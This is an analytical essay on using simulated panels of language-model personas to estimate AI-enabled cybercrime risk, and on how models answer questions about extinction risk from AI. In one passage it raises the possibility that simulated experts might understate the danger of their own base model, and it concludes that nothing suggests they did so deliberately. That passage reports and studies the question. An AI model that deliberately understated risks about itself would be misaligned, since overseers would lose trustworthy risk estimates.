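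Narrow ranges can even make AI appear to reduce risk. For quantities, SaferAI fits a distribution whose mean is

$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible values and $m$ is the most likely one. Suppose historical data suggest that a quantity is most likely 50 but could be anything from 10 to 500. The mean is then 118. A simulated expert who thinks AI will raise the most likely value to 60, and gives a tidy range of 40 to 80, brings the mean down to 60. The expert expected an increase, and the model records a fall of nearly half.

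In two of the scenarios that only simulated experts estimated, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, the expected damage was lower with late-2025 AI than with no AI. SaferAI attributes this partly to the narrow, symmetrical ranges and partly to the simulated experts' frequent argument that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

The simulated panel also sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder benchmark task. This contradicts its instructions, which state that an AI system that can solve a task can also solve all the easier ones. The human experts could see all the task descriptions and keep their answers consistent, while the published prompt contains only one task at a time. SaferAI suggests two other possible reasons. The model may have responded to how relevant a task was to the attack step, or its judgment of difficulty may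 have been more accurate than SaferAI's ranking.

### Did the simulated panel miss the danger?

SaferAI thinks the simulated totals may be systematically too low, and the reasons each panel gave offer some support for this. Whether AI would help criminals get paid was one of the steps the human experts disagreed on most. Some thought AI could make criminals more persuasive, particularly in countries where English is not the main language, or help them find more valuable data to threaten the victim with. Others thought company policy and professional negotiators would determine whether the victim paid. Almost all the simulated experts thought AI would make little difference, because payment depends on the victim's finances, backups and insurance.

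The two panels also differed over the size of the ransom. Human experts suggested that nastier attacks, such as threatening to harm hospital patients, could push payments much higher. The simulated experts treated the victim's revenue as a firm limit, a reasonable argument that some of the human experts shared. But the people who saw the greatest danger imagined criminals changing their methods, and that idea hardly appears in SaferAI's summary of the simulated rationales.

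A second possibility is that the simulated panel was right to be sceptical. The methodology paper attributes the gap to the simulated experts' doubts about Cybench. An AI system that can solve every puzzle in a hacking competition may still be of limited use against a real company. Jakub Krys, a co-author of the study, wrote in a discussion of the project that some of the human experts had also complained that a benchmark task had little to do with the attack step they were estimating.

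Scepticism about puzzles doesn't fully explain the results, though. The probabilities depend on the same two benchmarks as the quantities, so doubts about the benchmarks should lower both. The limited room for probabilities to rise may have hidden this effect on the probabilities, but the model may also be specifically bad at predicting growth in the number of attackers or in what they do.

The instructions may also have contributed. Each persona has a "Bias" line. The defender's calls for conservative estimates of what attackers can do, the malware engineer's stresses technical difficulty, and the compliance officer's is risk-averse and emphasises the effectiveness of security controls. The published estimation prompt adds that the AI system's errors slow attackers down and make failure more likely. These instructions are defensible, but they made the panel likely to find obstacles. SaferAI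 could test this explanation cheaply by rewriting those lines and running the panel again.

The worry about using AI to judge AI applies directly here. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score, 55%, to represent the state of the art. At that level, the simulated experts were in effect estimating how much their own base model would help criminals, and at the higher level they were judging a stronger successor. But the prompts mention only a hypothetical AI system, and nothing in the results suggests that the simulated experts deliberately understated the risk.

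### Why the human estimates can't settle it

The human panel is a weak standard for judging the simulated one. SaferAI describes its nine experts as a convenience sample, and the 34 who were approached but didn't take part might have given different answers. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks on one parameter.

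SaferAI reasoned that an expert whose answer is far from everyone else's should give a wider range, so it calculated the correlation between distance and range width for each human expert. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. A low correlation isn't always a fault, since an expert can be confident in an answer no one else gave and still be correct. The simulated experts did worse on this measure, but neither panel's ranges are a reliable guide to how wrong its estimates might be.

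Only data on real attacks could show which panel was more accurate, and *Quantitative AI risk assessment* acknowledges that the team has not yet checked its models against any. The methodology paper suggests some ways to do this. Researchers could publish predictions before an uplift trial, and security companies could check whether the number of double-extortion attacks per group rises substantially once AI systems master BountyBench, as one of the models predicts.

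The second test would be hard to interpret. AI systems and cybercrime are both changing quickly, so a rise in attacks might have other causes. The risk models also assume that defences stay the same. If attacks didn't rise as predicted, the simulated panel's low estimates might have been right, or companies might have used AI to fix their software first.

### The eight scenarios without a human panel

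In the other eight scenarios, the simulated panel produced every estimate of what AI adds, and the only human check was one expert's review. SaferAI calls the comparison on the ninth "tentatively promising" but warns against using the figures directly for decisions without further validation. It considers them useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first.

That would be reasonable if the simulated panel underestimated every scenario by about the same factor, because the ranking would stay the same. But the narrow ranges make this unlikely. Replacing a long-tailed historical range with a narrow one lowers the mean most where the original uncertainty was greatest, and this may be partly why espionage was among the scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce risk. Small estimated differences between scenarios are therefore weak evidence of which deserves attention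 first.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* questioned multiplying so many separate estimates. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, but SaferAI's models treat these parameters as independent. The commenter thought experts would do better to estimate the total damage directly, since they could account for such reactions, and that agreement on narrow questions might conceal disagreement about how the parts fit together.

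Krys replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that with broad ones they often picture different scenarios without realising it. He conceded that the team doesn't know whether the gain in accuracy remains once the estimates are multiplied together. The answer matters for simulated panels because the detailed models create the need for thousands of estimates. Nine experts could estimate total damage for all nine scenarios in far less time than it took them to fill in one detailed model. Krys said the team would like to collect direct estimates and use them to calibrate the detailed ones, but has so far lacked the experts' time and the money to pay for it.

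## Scalable Delphi: simulated panels tested against benchmarks and past expert studies

SaferAI could compare its simulated panel only with nine people whose own estimates nobody could check. Lorenz and Fritz tested Scalable Delphi, their procedure with five personas and a mediator, on questions with known answers. Their results are probably the strongest evidence so far for simulated panels, at least for estimating quantities.

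Nobody can check an estimate of a latent quantity directly, so Lorenz and Fritz use two tests that any good estimator would pass. A simulated panel should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve with relevant evidence and get worse without it. They treat a panel that fails either test as disqualified. They count agreement with human experts and sensible written reasons only as extra support, because experts can be wrong too.

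Analysts already test human experts in much the same way. The experts in Cooke's panels answered questions from their own fields that had known answers, and their scores gave some idea of how far to trust their other answers. Whether human or simulated, a panel can pass every test and still be wrong about the quantity that matters if that quantity differs from the test questions in some important way.

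### Predicting a missing benchmark score

The known answers came from three cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used, had published success rates for 20 AI agents (language models with tools for carrying out tasks). CyberGym had success rates for 23 agents that tried to write working exploits for 1,507 known software flaws. BountyBench scored ten agents separately on finding, exploiting and patching flaws, for a total of 30 scores.

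Lorenz and Fritz hid each of these 73 scores in turn, gave the panel all the other scores from the same benchmark and descriptions of the agents and tasks, and asked it to estimate the hidden score. They took the mean of the five personas' estimates as the panel's answer. The table gives the average error in percentage points and the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual scores, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

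| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Averaging the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 ($r$ = 0.97) | 6.1 ($r$ = 0.95) | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 ($r$ = 0.97) | 4.9 ($r$ = 0.98) | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 ($r$ = 0.91) | 4.9 ($r$ = 0.93) | 16.7 |

Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well, though both came out after all three benchmarks and may have been trained on the results. Llama 4 Maverick, the only one of the five that doesn't reason at length before answering, missed by 10.8 points on Cybench.

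The panels' good results don't seem to come from memorized scores. An early version of Cybench predates the training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so Lorenz and Fritz asked both models to state the agents' Cybench scores without giving them any other information. The models' errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points, about four and three times the panels' errors. On the few agents whose scores appeared after each model's cutoff, the panels' errors rose only slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points.

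However, the average of the other agents' scores is an easy baseline to beat, because closely related models tend to score alike. On Cybench, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.1 Opus both scored 38%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 17.5% and 20%. Copying the score of each model's close relative would have given nearly the right answer for all four. That rule, or a regression on the agents' scores on other benchmarks, would be a fairer baseline for the panel.

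The correlations on BountyBench are also less impressive than they look. The agents found 0 to 12.5% of the flaws but patched 25 to 90% of them, so a panel could get a high correlation just by predicting higher success rates for patching than for finding. Within a single type of task, the correlation was 0.71.

The benchmark test also omitted the mediator and second round that make the procedure a Delphi. Each persona answered once, so the test measures the accuracy of the average of five first answers. It doesn't measure whether the simulated discussion makes estimates better or worse, but the repeated human studies give some evidence on that.

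### Taking the evidence away

To see whether the panels used the evidence they received, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the test with some of it missing. In one version, the panel received only numbers, without the names of the agents or the benchmark. Two other versions identified either the benchmark or the agents.

With only numbers, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22, and on CyberGym from 0.92 to −0.40. The negative values look odd but are what guesswork produces in a test like this. Suppose a panellist with no other information always guesses the average of the visible scores. If there are $n$ scores with an overall mean of $\bar{x}$, and $x_i$ is the hidden one, the guess is

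$$\frac{n\bar{x}-x_i}{n-1}$$

This falls as the hidden score rises, so the correlation would be exactly −1. Mildly negative correlations are therefore a sign that the panel had almost no useful information, which is the result one would hope for after removing it. A panel that still did well would have been getting its answers from another source.

Nearly all the improvement came from the agents' names, and a description of the benchmark alone barely helped. So the panel's skill at this task depends mostly on what the base model has learned about other AI systems' abilities.

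Lorenz and Fritz give one example of how a persona's reasoning changes when it is given model names. Without the names, it estimated the missing score at 32.5% because the other scores rose in small steps. With them, it estimated about 30%, on the grounds that GPT-4o was weaker than the recent Claude models but clearly stronger than o3-mini. The second argument is much better and reads like an expert's, but GPT-4o actually scored 12.5%, well below o3-mini's 22.5%. One case proves little, but it is a reason not to judge a simulated panel by how well it explains its estimates.

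The panels were worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Each persona gave a plausible range with its estimate, but the true score fell inside that range in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. This is a limitation for a risk model like SaferAI's, which takes the ranges as inputs.

The estimates were fairly well calibrated. When Lorenz and Fritz sorted the two frontier models' predictions into bands and compared each band's average with the actual success rate, the typical gap was 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. On CyberGym, the biggest gap was in the top band, where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see.

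### Malware: agreement with one human panel out of two

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts. The first was SaferAI's malware pilot, in which experts estimated a criminal group's chance of developing working malware with AI, given a 25% chance without it. The experts worked in two separate groups. The figures below are averages of the final estimates that Murray and colleagues published.

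| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

GPT-5.1's panel differed from panel A by 5.0 points on average. Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8 points, and its estimates were generally higher than panel A's. Panel B differed from panel A by 16.6 points, so both simulated panels were closer to panel A than panel B was.

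Both panels were tiny. Three or four people answered each question in panel A, and two or three in panel B. By the last three tasks, panel B was down to two people, who gave identical answers. Matching panel A therefore only means matching a few people on one afternoon. And because GPT-5.1 was so close to panel A, it must have been at least 11.6 points from panel B.

The human panels disagreed about how much a system that can solve hard technical problems would help criminals, which matters a great deal to AI risk. Panel A thought it would help a lot because many criminals have limited skills. Panel B thought that hacking puzzles are tidy and isolated, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. One member of panel B wrote after the discussion that a puzzle's resemblance to a real network mattered more than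 its difficulty.

An analyst who had only the GPT-5.1 panel would have received something close to panel A's answer, without learning how much other specialists disagreed. Panel A thought the most capable AI in the study would add 47 points to the criminals' chances, while the other specialists thought it would add 13. In this case, the simulation hid the views of a less worried minority. If the same thing happened with a base model that leaned towards panel B, the simulation would hide the views of the people with the strongest concerns.

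Lorenz and Fritz also cite the rise in the simulated panels' estimates with task difficulty as evidence in the panels' favour, but the study design makes such a rise easy to produce. Murray and colleagues presented the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some of their participants said this order had tempted them to raise their estimate each time. The simulated panellists went through the tasks in the same order and could see their own earlier answers. Shuffling the tasks would be a more demanding test of whether their estimates follow difficulty.

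The simulated and human panels disagreed on Unbreakable, the one task whose ranking was doubtful. Some of the human experts suspected that it had taken people a long time because it was tedious, and the two human panels gave it 39% and 30%. The simulated panels gave it 51 to 61%, about what its official rank would suggest.

### Ransomware: a misread question and two very different counts

Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 the same worksheets that SaferAI's nine experts had used for ransomware, and ran two rounds this time. The simulated panels' probabilities were again close to the human ones, though the worksheets had again supplied starting values. The simulated panels' ransom estimates were far too low. Both panels' first estimates were below the average payment criminals collect without any AI.

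The worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts estimated the average payment among victims who pay. Four of the five personas on each simulated panel instead estimated the average per successful attack, starting from $165,000 (30% of $550,000) and adjusting upwards. The worksheet was ambiguous, so the personas' reading was reasonable.

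Lorenz and Fritz found the multiplication only in Opus 4.1's reasoning traces, the text it produces before answering, and never in its written rationales. When they reworded the question to ask for the average payment among victims who pay, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's panel then stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability, while Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level.

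This shows the value of being able to rerun a panel. The full ransomware exercise with GPT-5.1 cost about $11 and took 11 minutes, compared with SaferAI's $10,000 and eight weeks for a human one. It would have been impractical to call nine busy experts back several times to answer one reworded question.

On this question, the simulated Delphi discussion made the Opus 4.1 panel less accurate, because the only persona that had read the question as the humans did changed its answer. That persona answered $575,000 in the first round. The mediator's summary then described one expert's estimate as notably higher than the rest, and the persona cut its estimate to $275,000. Its reasoning trace reads "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom". The equivalent persona on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others were confusing the size of the ransom with the chance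 of payment.

Lorenz and Fritz knew to look for a misunderstanding because they had human answers for comparison. In the eight SaferAI scenarios without a human panel, a similar error could easily go unnoticed. The same mistake may explain some of SaferAI's results. A panellist who makes it gives an estimate 70% below the human figure, and 70% is also the largest gap SaferAI found between its simulated and human estimates of quantities. That could be a coincidence, since SaferAI used a different model and different prompts, but it is worth checking before attributing the gap to excessive caution.

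If researchers look for ambiguities and reword questions only where the simulated panels disagree with people, measured agreement will go up even if the simulated panels are no better. Lorenz and Fritz partly guard against this by publishing the estimates from both wordings.

They did not find an explanation for the other large gap. The table shows the panels' final median estimates for criminals with the most capable AI in the study. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

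| | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Both simulated panels listed the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement and a limited supply of profitable victims, but they disagreed about how much growth those obstacles would allow. GPT-5.1's personas treated the AI system as something like a very good technical assistant that would nearly triple the number of groups. Opus 4.1's personas expected it to open the business to people without technical skills and multiply the number of groups by almost 18.

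This changes how to read SaferAI's comparison, since its low counts came from a panel running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Opus 4.1, an earlier model from the same company, the counts were several times higher than the human ones. The sceptical instructions in SaferAI's prompts may account for part of the difference. But it now seems unlikely that simulated panels generally err in one direction, so an analyst can't correct the panels' estimates simply by raising them.

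### Ice sheets: a field without AI in it

In the third study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, 2019), a panel of 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 5 °C of warming, their median estimate for 2100 was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178. Lorenz and Fritz chose this study to see whether their method works outside AI and crime. They wrote new personas, such as a geophysicist who studies Antarctic ice shelves and a modeller who simulates ice sheets, and asked them for low, middle and high estimates for four dates between 2050 and 2300.

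The simulated panels generally gave lower estimates than the human panel. For 2050 with strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human panel's 120. Lorenz and Fritz describe the panels as close to one another at short horizons, which is fair in millimetres but less so as a ratio. For 2300, GPT-5.1's estimate was still about half the human figure, while Opus 4.1's was only slightly below it, and the two models differed by a factor of 2.6.

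Both models' training data probably included descriptions of this study, since it is well known and predates them. Their answers should have been closer to its results if they were reproducing them, so the models appear to have generated their own answers, which were only moderately accurate.

The simulated panels described uncertainty better here than SaferAI's had. Their ranges widened with time and warming and were skewed towards higher values, as the human experts' were. One possible reason is that the panels were asked directly for a value that the sea level had only a 5% chance of exceeding.

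Lorenz and Fritz also used the ice sheets to show how a simulated panel can update an old assessment. They gave GPT-5.1's panel satellite-era measurements from the years after the original study. In these measurements, each ice sheet had added only 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres more to sea level than its earlier trend implied, with margins of error at least three times as large. The panel's median estimates then fell by 11 to 28%. The estimate for 2300 with strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres.

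The direction of the shift makes sense, because the ice had not been melting noticeably faster than before. Its size is harder to defend, because a few years of ambiguous data lowered a projection spanning almost three centuries by a fifth. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the shift was the right size, and their test of whether estimates respond to evidence wouldn't show whether it was. For someone deciding how high to build a sea wall, a panel that overreacts to each new measurement could be worse than one that stays out of date.

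### Where the variety comes from

To measure how much variety the personas add on the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz compared different personas on the same base model with the same persona on different base models.

| Average difference, in percentage points | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same base model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Same persona, different base models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

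Switching the base model from GPT-5.1 to Opus 4.1 changes the answers about twice as much as switching the simulated expert from a malware engineer to a compliance officer, and about nine times as much after the mediator's summary. A panel run on one base model has a small effective size even before the discussion, which then removes most of the visible disagreement.

The 4.4-point gap between base models remained partly because each panel ran on a single model. GPT-5.1's personas never saw Opus 4.1's arguments, and in a mixed panel this gap might have shrunk as well.

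People also move towards the group, but by less. Lorenz and Fritz's measure of spread for the ransomware panels fell from 0.73 before discussion to 0.55 after it among the human experts, and from 0.49 to 0.19 in Opus 4.1's panel. GPT-5.1's panel had little disagreement to begin with, at 0.10. The simulated panellists also mentioned the group's average or feedback in about half of their rationales, while the human experts almost never did. There was no feedback in the first round, so nearly every simulated rationale in the second must have mentioned it.

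One likely cause is that all the personas read the same evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, using three copies of a small OpenAI model to forecast 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. When all three copies had the same documents, one exchange of views removed 90 to 92% of the variance in their forecasts. The drop from 2.4 to 0.5 points on the ransomware questions is about as steep, implying a fall in variance of around 96%.

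Randomly dividing some of the documents among the copies didn't help, because the copies still converged just as much. But when all the copies shared the most relevant half and divided the rest evenly by relevance, the loss fell to 73%. The forecasts also improved, with a Brier score of 0.178 instead of 0.193 (lower is better). However, the same method averaged 0.189 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so most of that improvement could disappear if Li and colleagues repeated the comparison.

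A simulated Delphi could borrow the idea by giving personas different sources, such as reports on criminal groups for the threat analyst and technical write-ups for the malware engineer. The personas would then differ more as real experts do, and their discussion would be useful because each would have information to share. In Li and colleagues' tests, forecasts got worse when the copies could exchange their numbers but not their reasons.

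In the same tests, the forecasts became more accurate after the exchange, even as the copies converged. Losing some disagreement may be acceptable if the purpose is to get a better average estimate of a quantity, but the final round is a poor guide to how divided experts are. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the spread of the first round and the differences between base models as signals of uncertainty.

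### From benchmark scores to real harm

The benchmark test is the only one of these with right answers, so the case for simulated panels depends heavily on how closely it resembles the estimates a risk model needs. In some ways the resemblance is poor. To predict one agent's score, the panel could look at 19 to 29 other scores from the same benchmark. For the malware question, it had only one figure, the 25% chance without AI, and had to estimate how much a more capable system would raise it.

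Most of the important questions about AI risk also concern systems more capable than any observed so far, and the panels were weakest on questions of this kind. Their estimates on CyberGym were furthest off when the hidden agent was better than all the visible ones. In the repeated studies, their estimates diverged further from those of the human experts, and from each other, as the AI became more capable or the date more distant. Lorenz and Fritz report this pattern themselves and suggest giving such estimates extra scrutiny.

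Jackson and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure AI systems in controlled, simplified conditions, while a risk model has to describe adaptive attackers and varied targets. They see expert judgement partly as a way to get from benchmark results to real-world risk. The malware study suggests that this step is the hard part, since the two human panels had the same information about the AI system but disagreed about what it meant for real criminals. Predicting a missing benchmark score doesn't require that step, so a panel could do it perfectly and still have no better idea than panel A or panel B of how much a puzzle-solving AI would help a gang.

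The base model's knowledge may not carry over either. Names made such a difference in the benchmark test because people write constantly about how AI models compare, but far less is public about how criminals recruit or why some of them give up. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier work that found language models' estimates were biased towards well-documented subjects and varied from one model to another. The ransomware counts fit that description. Jackson and colleagues also think simulated estimates have yet to be shown to be accurate in absolute terms, and nobody has shown this for quantities like these.

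Researchers could run a closer test using the figures that security companies and law enforcement agencies publish on how many ransomware groups are active and what share of victims pay. They could give simulated panels only the sort of evidence package that a risk modeller would have, and ask them to predict figures published after the models' training ended. These figures are imperfect and would not isolate the effect of AI. But they measure what criminals and victims do, so a panel that could predict them would deserve more trust than one that can predict benchmark scores.

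Jackson and colleagues argue that someone choosing between safety measures may need only a rough idea of which would help most, while someone setting a limit on acceptable risk needs a cautious upper bound. The evidence for simulated panels is better suited to choosing between measures, since both base models' estimates, like the human experts', indicate that more capable AI means more successful attacks. It gives little support for using the panels to set risk limits, because at the highest level of AI capability in the ransomware study, the two base models' estimates imply numbers of attempted attacks that differ nearly nineteenfold.

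## How models answer the question of human extinction from AI

Language models agree with one another much more closely than AI researchers do about whether AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. People have written far more about this question than about ransomware gangs. Little information about those gangs is public, and GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 disagreed enormously about them.

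For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) had put the same question, word for word, to AI researchers in 2023. Kauk asked each model five times at each of its reasoning settings, without web access, at a total cost of about $35. The table uses each model's average answer at its default setting.

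| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number answering | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI is higher than the researchers', but their mean is lower. A minority of researchers gave very high answers, which pulled the researchers' mean to more than three times their median. No similar minority of models did so, and the models' mean and median are almost the same.

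Averaging five runs makes the models look a little more alike than they are. Judging by how much Kauk's repeated answers varied, single answers would have a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers' figure.

Using several base models can add variety to a panel, but on this question the answers from even 241 models had only a fifth of the spread of the researchers' answers.

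### Newer models, dearer models and longer reasoning

Newer models' estimates are closer together than older models'. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released on or after that date. The estimates neither rose nor fell with release date. If the trend continues, a panel of the latest models will have less variety than a panel of older ones.

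More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) to 13.2% for models priced at $16. Kauk uses price as a rough measure of capability and considers whether the more capable models' higher estimates might reflect real information about what such systems can do. The results fit that idea but don't establish it, because expensive models could also have absorbed more of what people worried about AI have written.

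Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, but it raised the upper bound of the 90% ranges that Kauk asked for. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper bound was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum setting and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning. Newer models also gave higher upper bounds. The models' estimates are converging on about 10%, but their ranges extend well above that.

A wide range from one model is no substitute for disagreement among people. A model's range of 2% to 30% reflects uncertainty, but two researchers who answer 2% and 30% may each be quite sure, for reasons the other could examine and dispute.

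About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, polls, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk counted these with a word search, which would also catch a phrase like "experts disagree". Kauk concludes that the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models to behave, and are unlikely to be independent judgements.

The models did not simply repeat the survey's result for this question, which was 5%. But 10% was the median for a similar question about losing control of AI in both 2022 and 2023, and 47% of the researchers who answered Kauk's version gave at least 10%. The models may have learned 10% as the experts' answer from news coverage of these surveys. This is a guess, but it would explain why models from so many companies give the same round number.

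Unlike the researchers' question, Kauk's prompt went on to describe four ways AI could cause a catastrophe, with examples such as engineered pathogens and automated warfare, and asked the model to pick the most likely. These descriptions could have raised the estimates, since the model received them before answering. Kauk used only one English prompt, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

### The researchers who disappear

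A researcher who puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 50% might want governments to halt the most advanced projects, while one who puts it at 0.1% might see a halt as a serious mistake. Neither estimate is close to anything in the middle 90% of the models' answers.

Neither would be an outlier in the human survey. At least one researcher in twenty answered 0%, and about one in twenty answered 70% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint of the survey, reports that the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points. The top quarter of researchers must therefore have answered 19% or more, while fewer than one model in twenty answered more than 15.8%.

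An official who relied on the models instead of surveying researchers would conclude that hardly any researchers put the risk above 16% and hardly any consider it negligible. Both conclusions would be badly wrong, even though the models' median is higher than the human median. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans".

The official would also miss the need to choose between the mean and the median. A policy based on the researchers' mean of 16.2% would be much more cautious than one based on their median of 5%, and there are arguments for each. The mean and median of the models' answers are both about 10%, which makes the choice seem unimportant.

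The models' answers also show little disagreement about how a catastrophe might happen. They chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, accidents within organisations in 1% and deliberate misuse almost never. Kauk has no matching figures for researchers. But when Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the next thirty years, 73% said that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Some of those researchers probably think misuse is the most likely route to extinction, though being concerned about it doesn't imply that.

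### What Kauk's results don't test

Kauk's prompt contained no personas and asked each model for its own best estimate, so the results show the models' default answers rather than how well they can imitate AI researchers. The same models might give a much wider range of answers if their prompts described a particular person.

No published study appears to have tested this by giving models the profiles of individual AI researchers, or of people from different camps in the AI safety debate, and comparing the output with those people's own answers. Such a test is possible because Grace and colleagues have released their participants' anonymised responses. A team could give a model one participant's answers about, for example, when AI will match human abilities and how much society should prioritise safety research, ask it to predict that person's estimate of extinction risk, and repeat this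 for all 1,321 participants.

A good simulation would reproduce the spread of answers as well as the median, and its predictions for individuals would be more accurate than a simple regression on the same information. Testing it against a new survey would reduce the risk of contamination. Until someone runs such a test, we won't know whether the missing disagreement comes from the models or just from asking them for their own view.

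### How divided the researchers are

A simulation would have to match a distribution of expert answers that is hard to determine. Grace and colleagues emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered them $50, and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. They randomly gave each participant one of three versions of the extinction question, and the preprint reports the results.

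| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered each version, but groups this large should have given more consistent answers if everyone had a settled probability in mind. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of such figures. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers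 asked.

On a separate question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans, 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

Several researchers have objected to the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who fear AI will cause extinction, and some required participants to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen.

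Other critics pointed out that some of the survey's funding came from organisations that support effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that there should be at least one survey on whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. She also noted that she had written a prominent piece setting out the counterarguments to extinction risk from AI.

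Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that junior people were more likely to respond. The preprint supports this with a comparison of samples of people who did and didn't respond. Those with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people working in industry were 61% as likely. These differences seem to have had little effect on the results. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to views about extremely bad outcomes, and the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both academia and industry.

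Interest in the subject made more difference. Participants who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it had a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. If the more interested group was overrepresented, the survey's figures would be somewhat too high. Checks on citations and employers can't detect people who, like Dietterich, didn't take part because of their beliefs.

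*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of the effect of self-selection. Attendees at a public event at Harvard answered a nearly identical question before it began, and their average estimate was 50.5%. They weren't a sample of experts, and the date also differed slightly. Still, personas based on people who attend such events would form a very different panel from personas based on conference papers.

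Dietterich's refusal is also a position in the debate, and simulated panels seldom include it. Of Kauk's 3,330 requests, 110 failed to produce a valid answer, 70 of them for technical reasons, so at most 40 replies, or about 1%, could have been refusals. An organiser may learn more from an expert who says a question is badly posed than from another percentage.

### What the experts disagree about

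Grace and colleagues report that a 2022 forecasting tournament asked for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. All three medians are below the models' 10%, but the models' question had no deadline and included disempowerment.

Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive. For the period up to 2100, the median expert gave 2% if progress until 2030 is slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.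 A single unconditional probability therefore reflects both how dangerous a person thinks AI is and how fast they expect it to improve.

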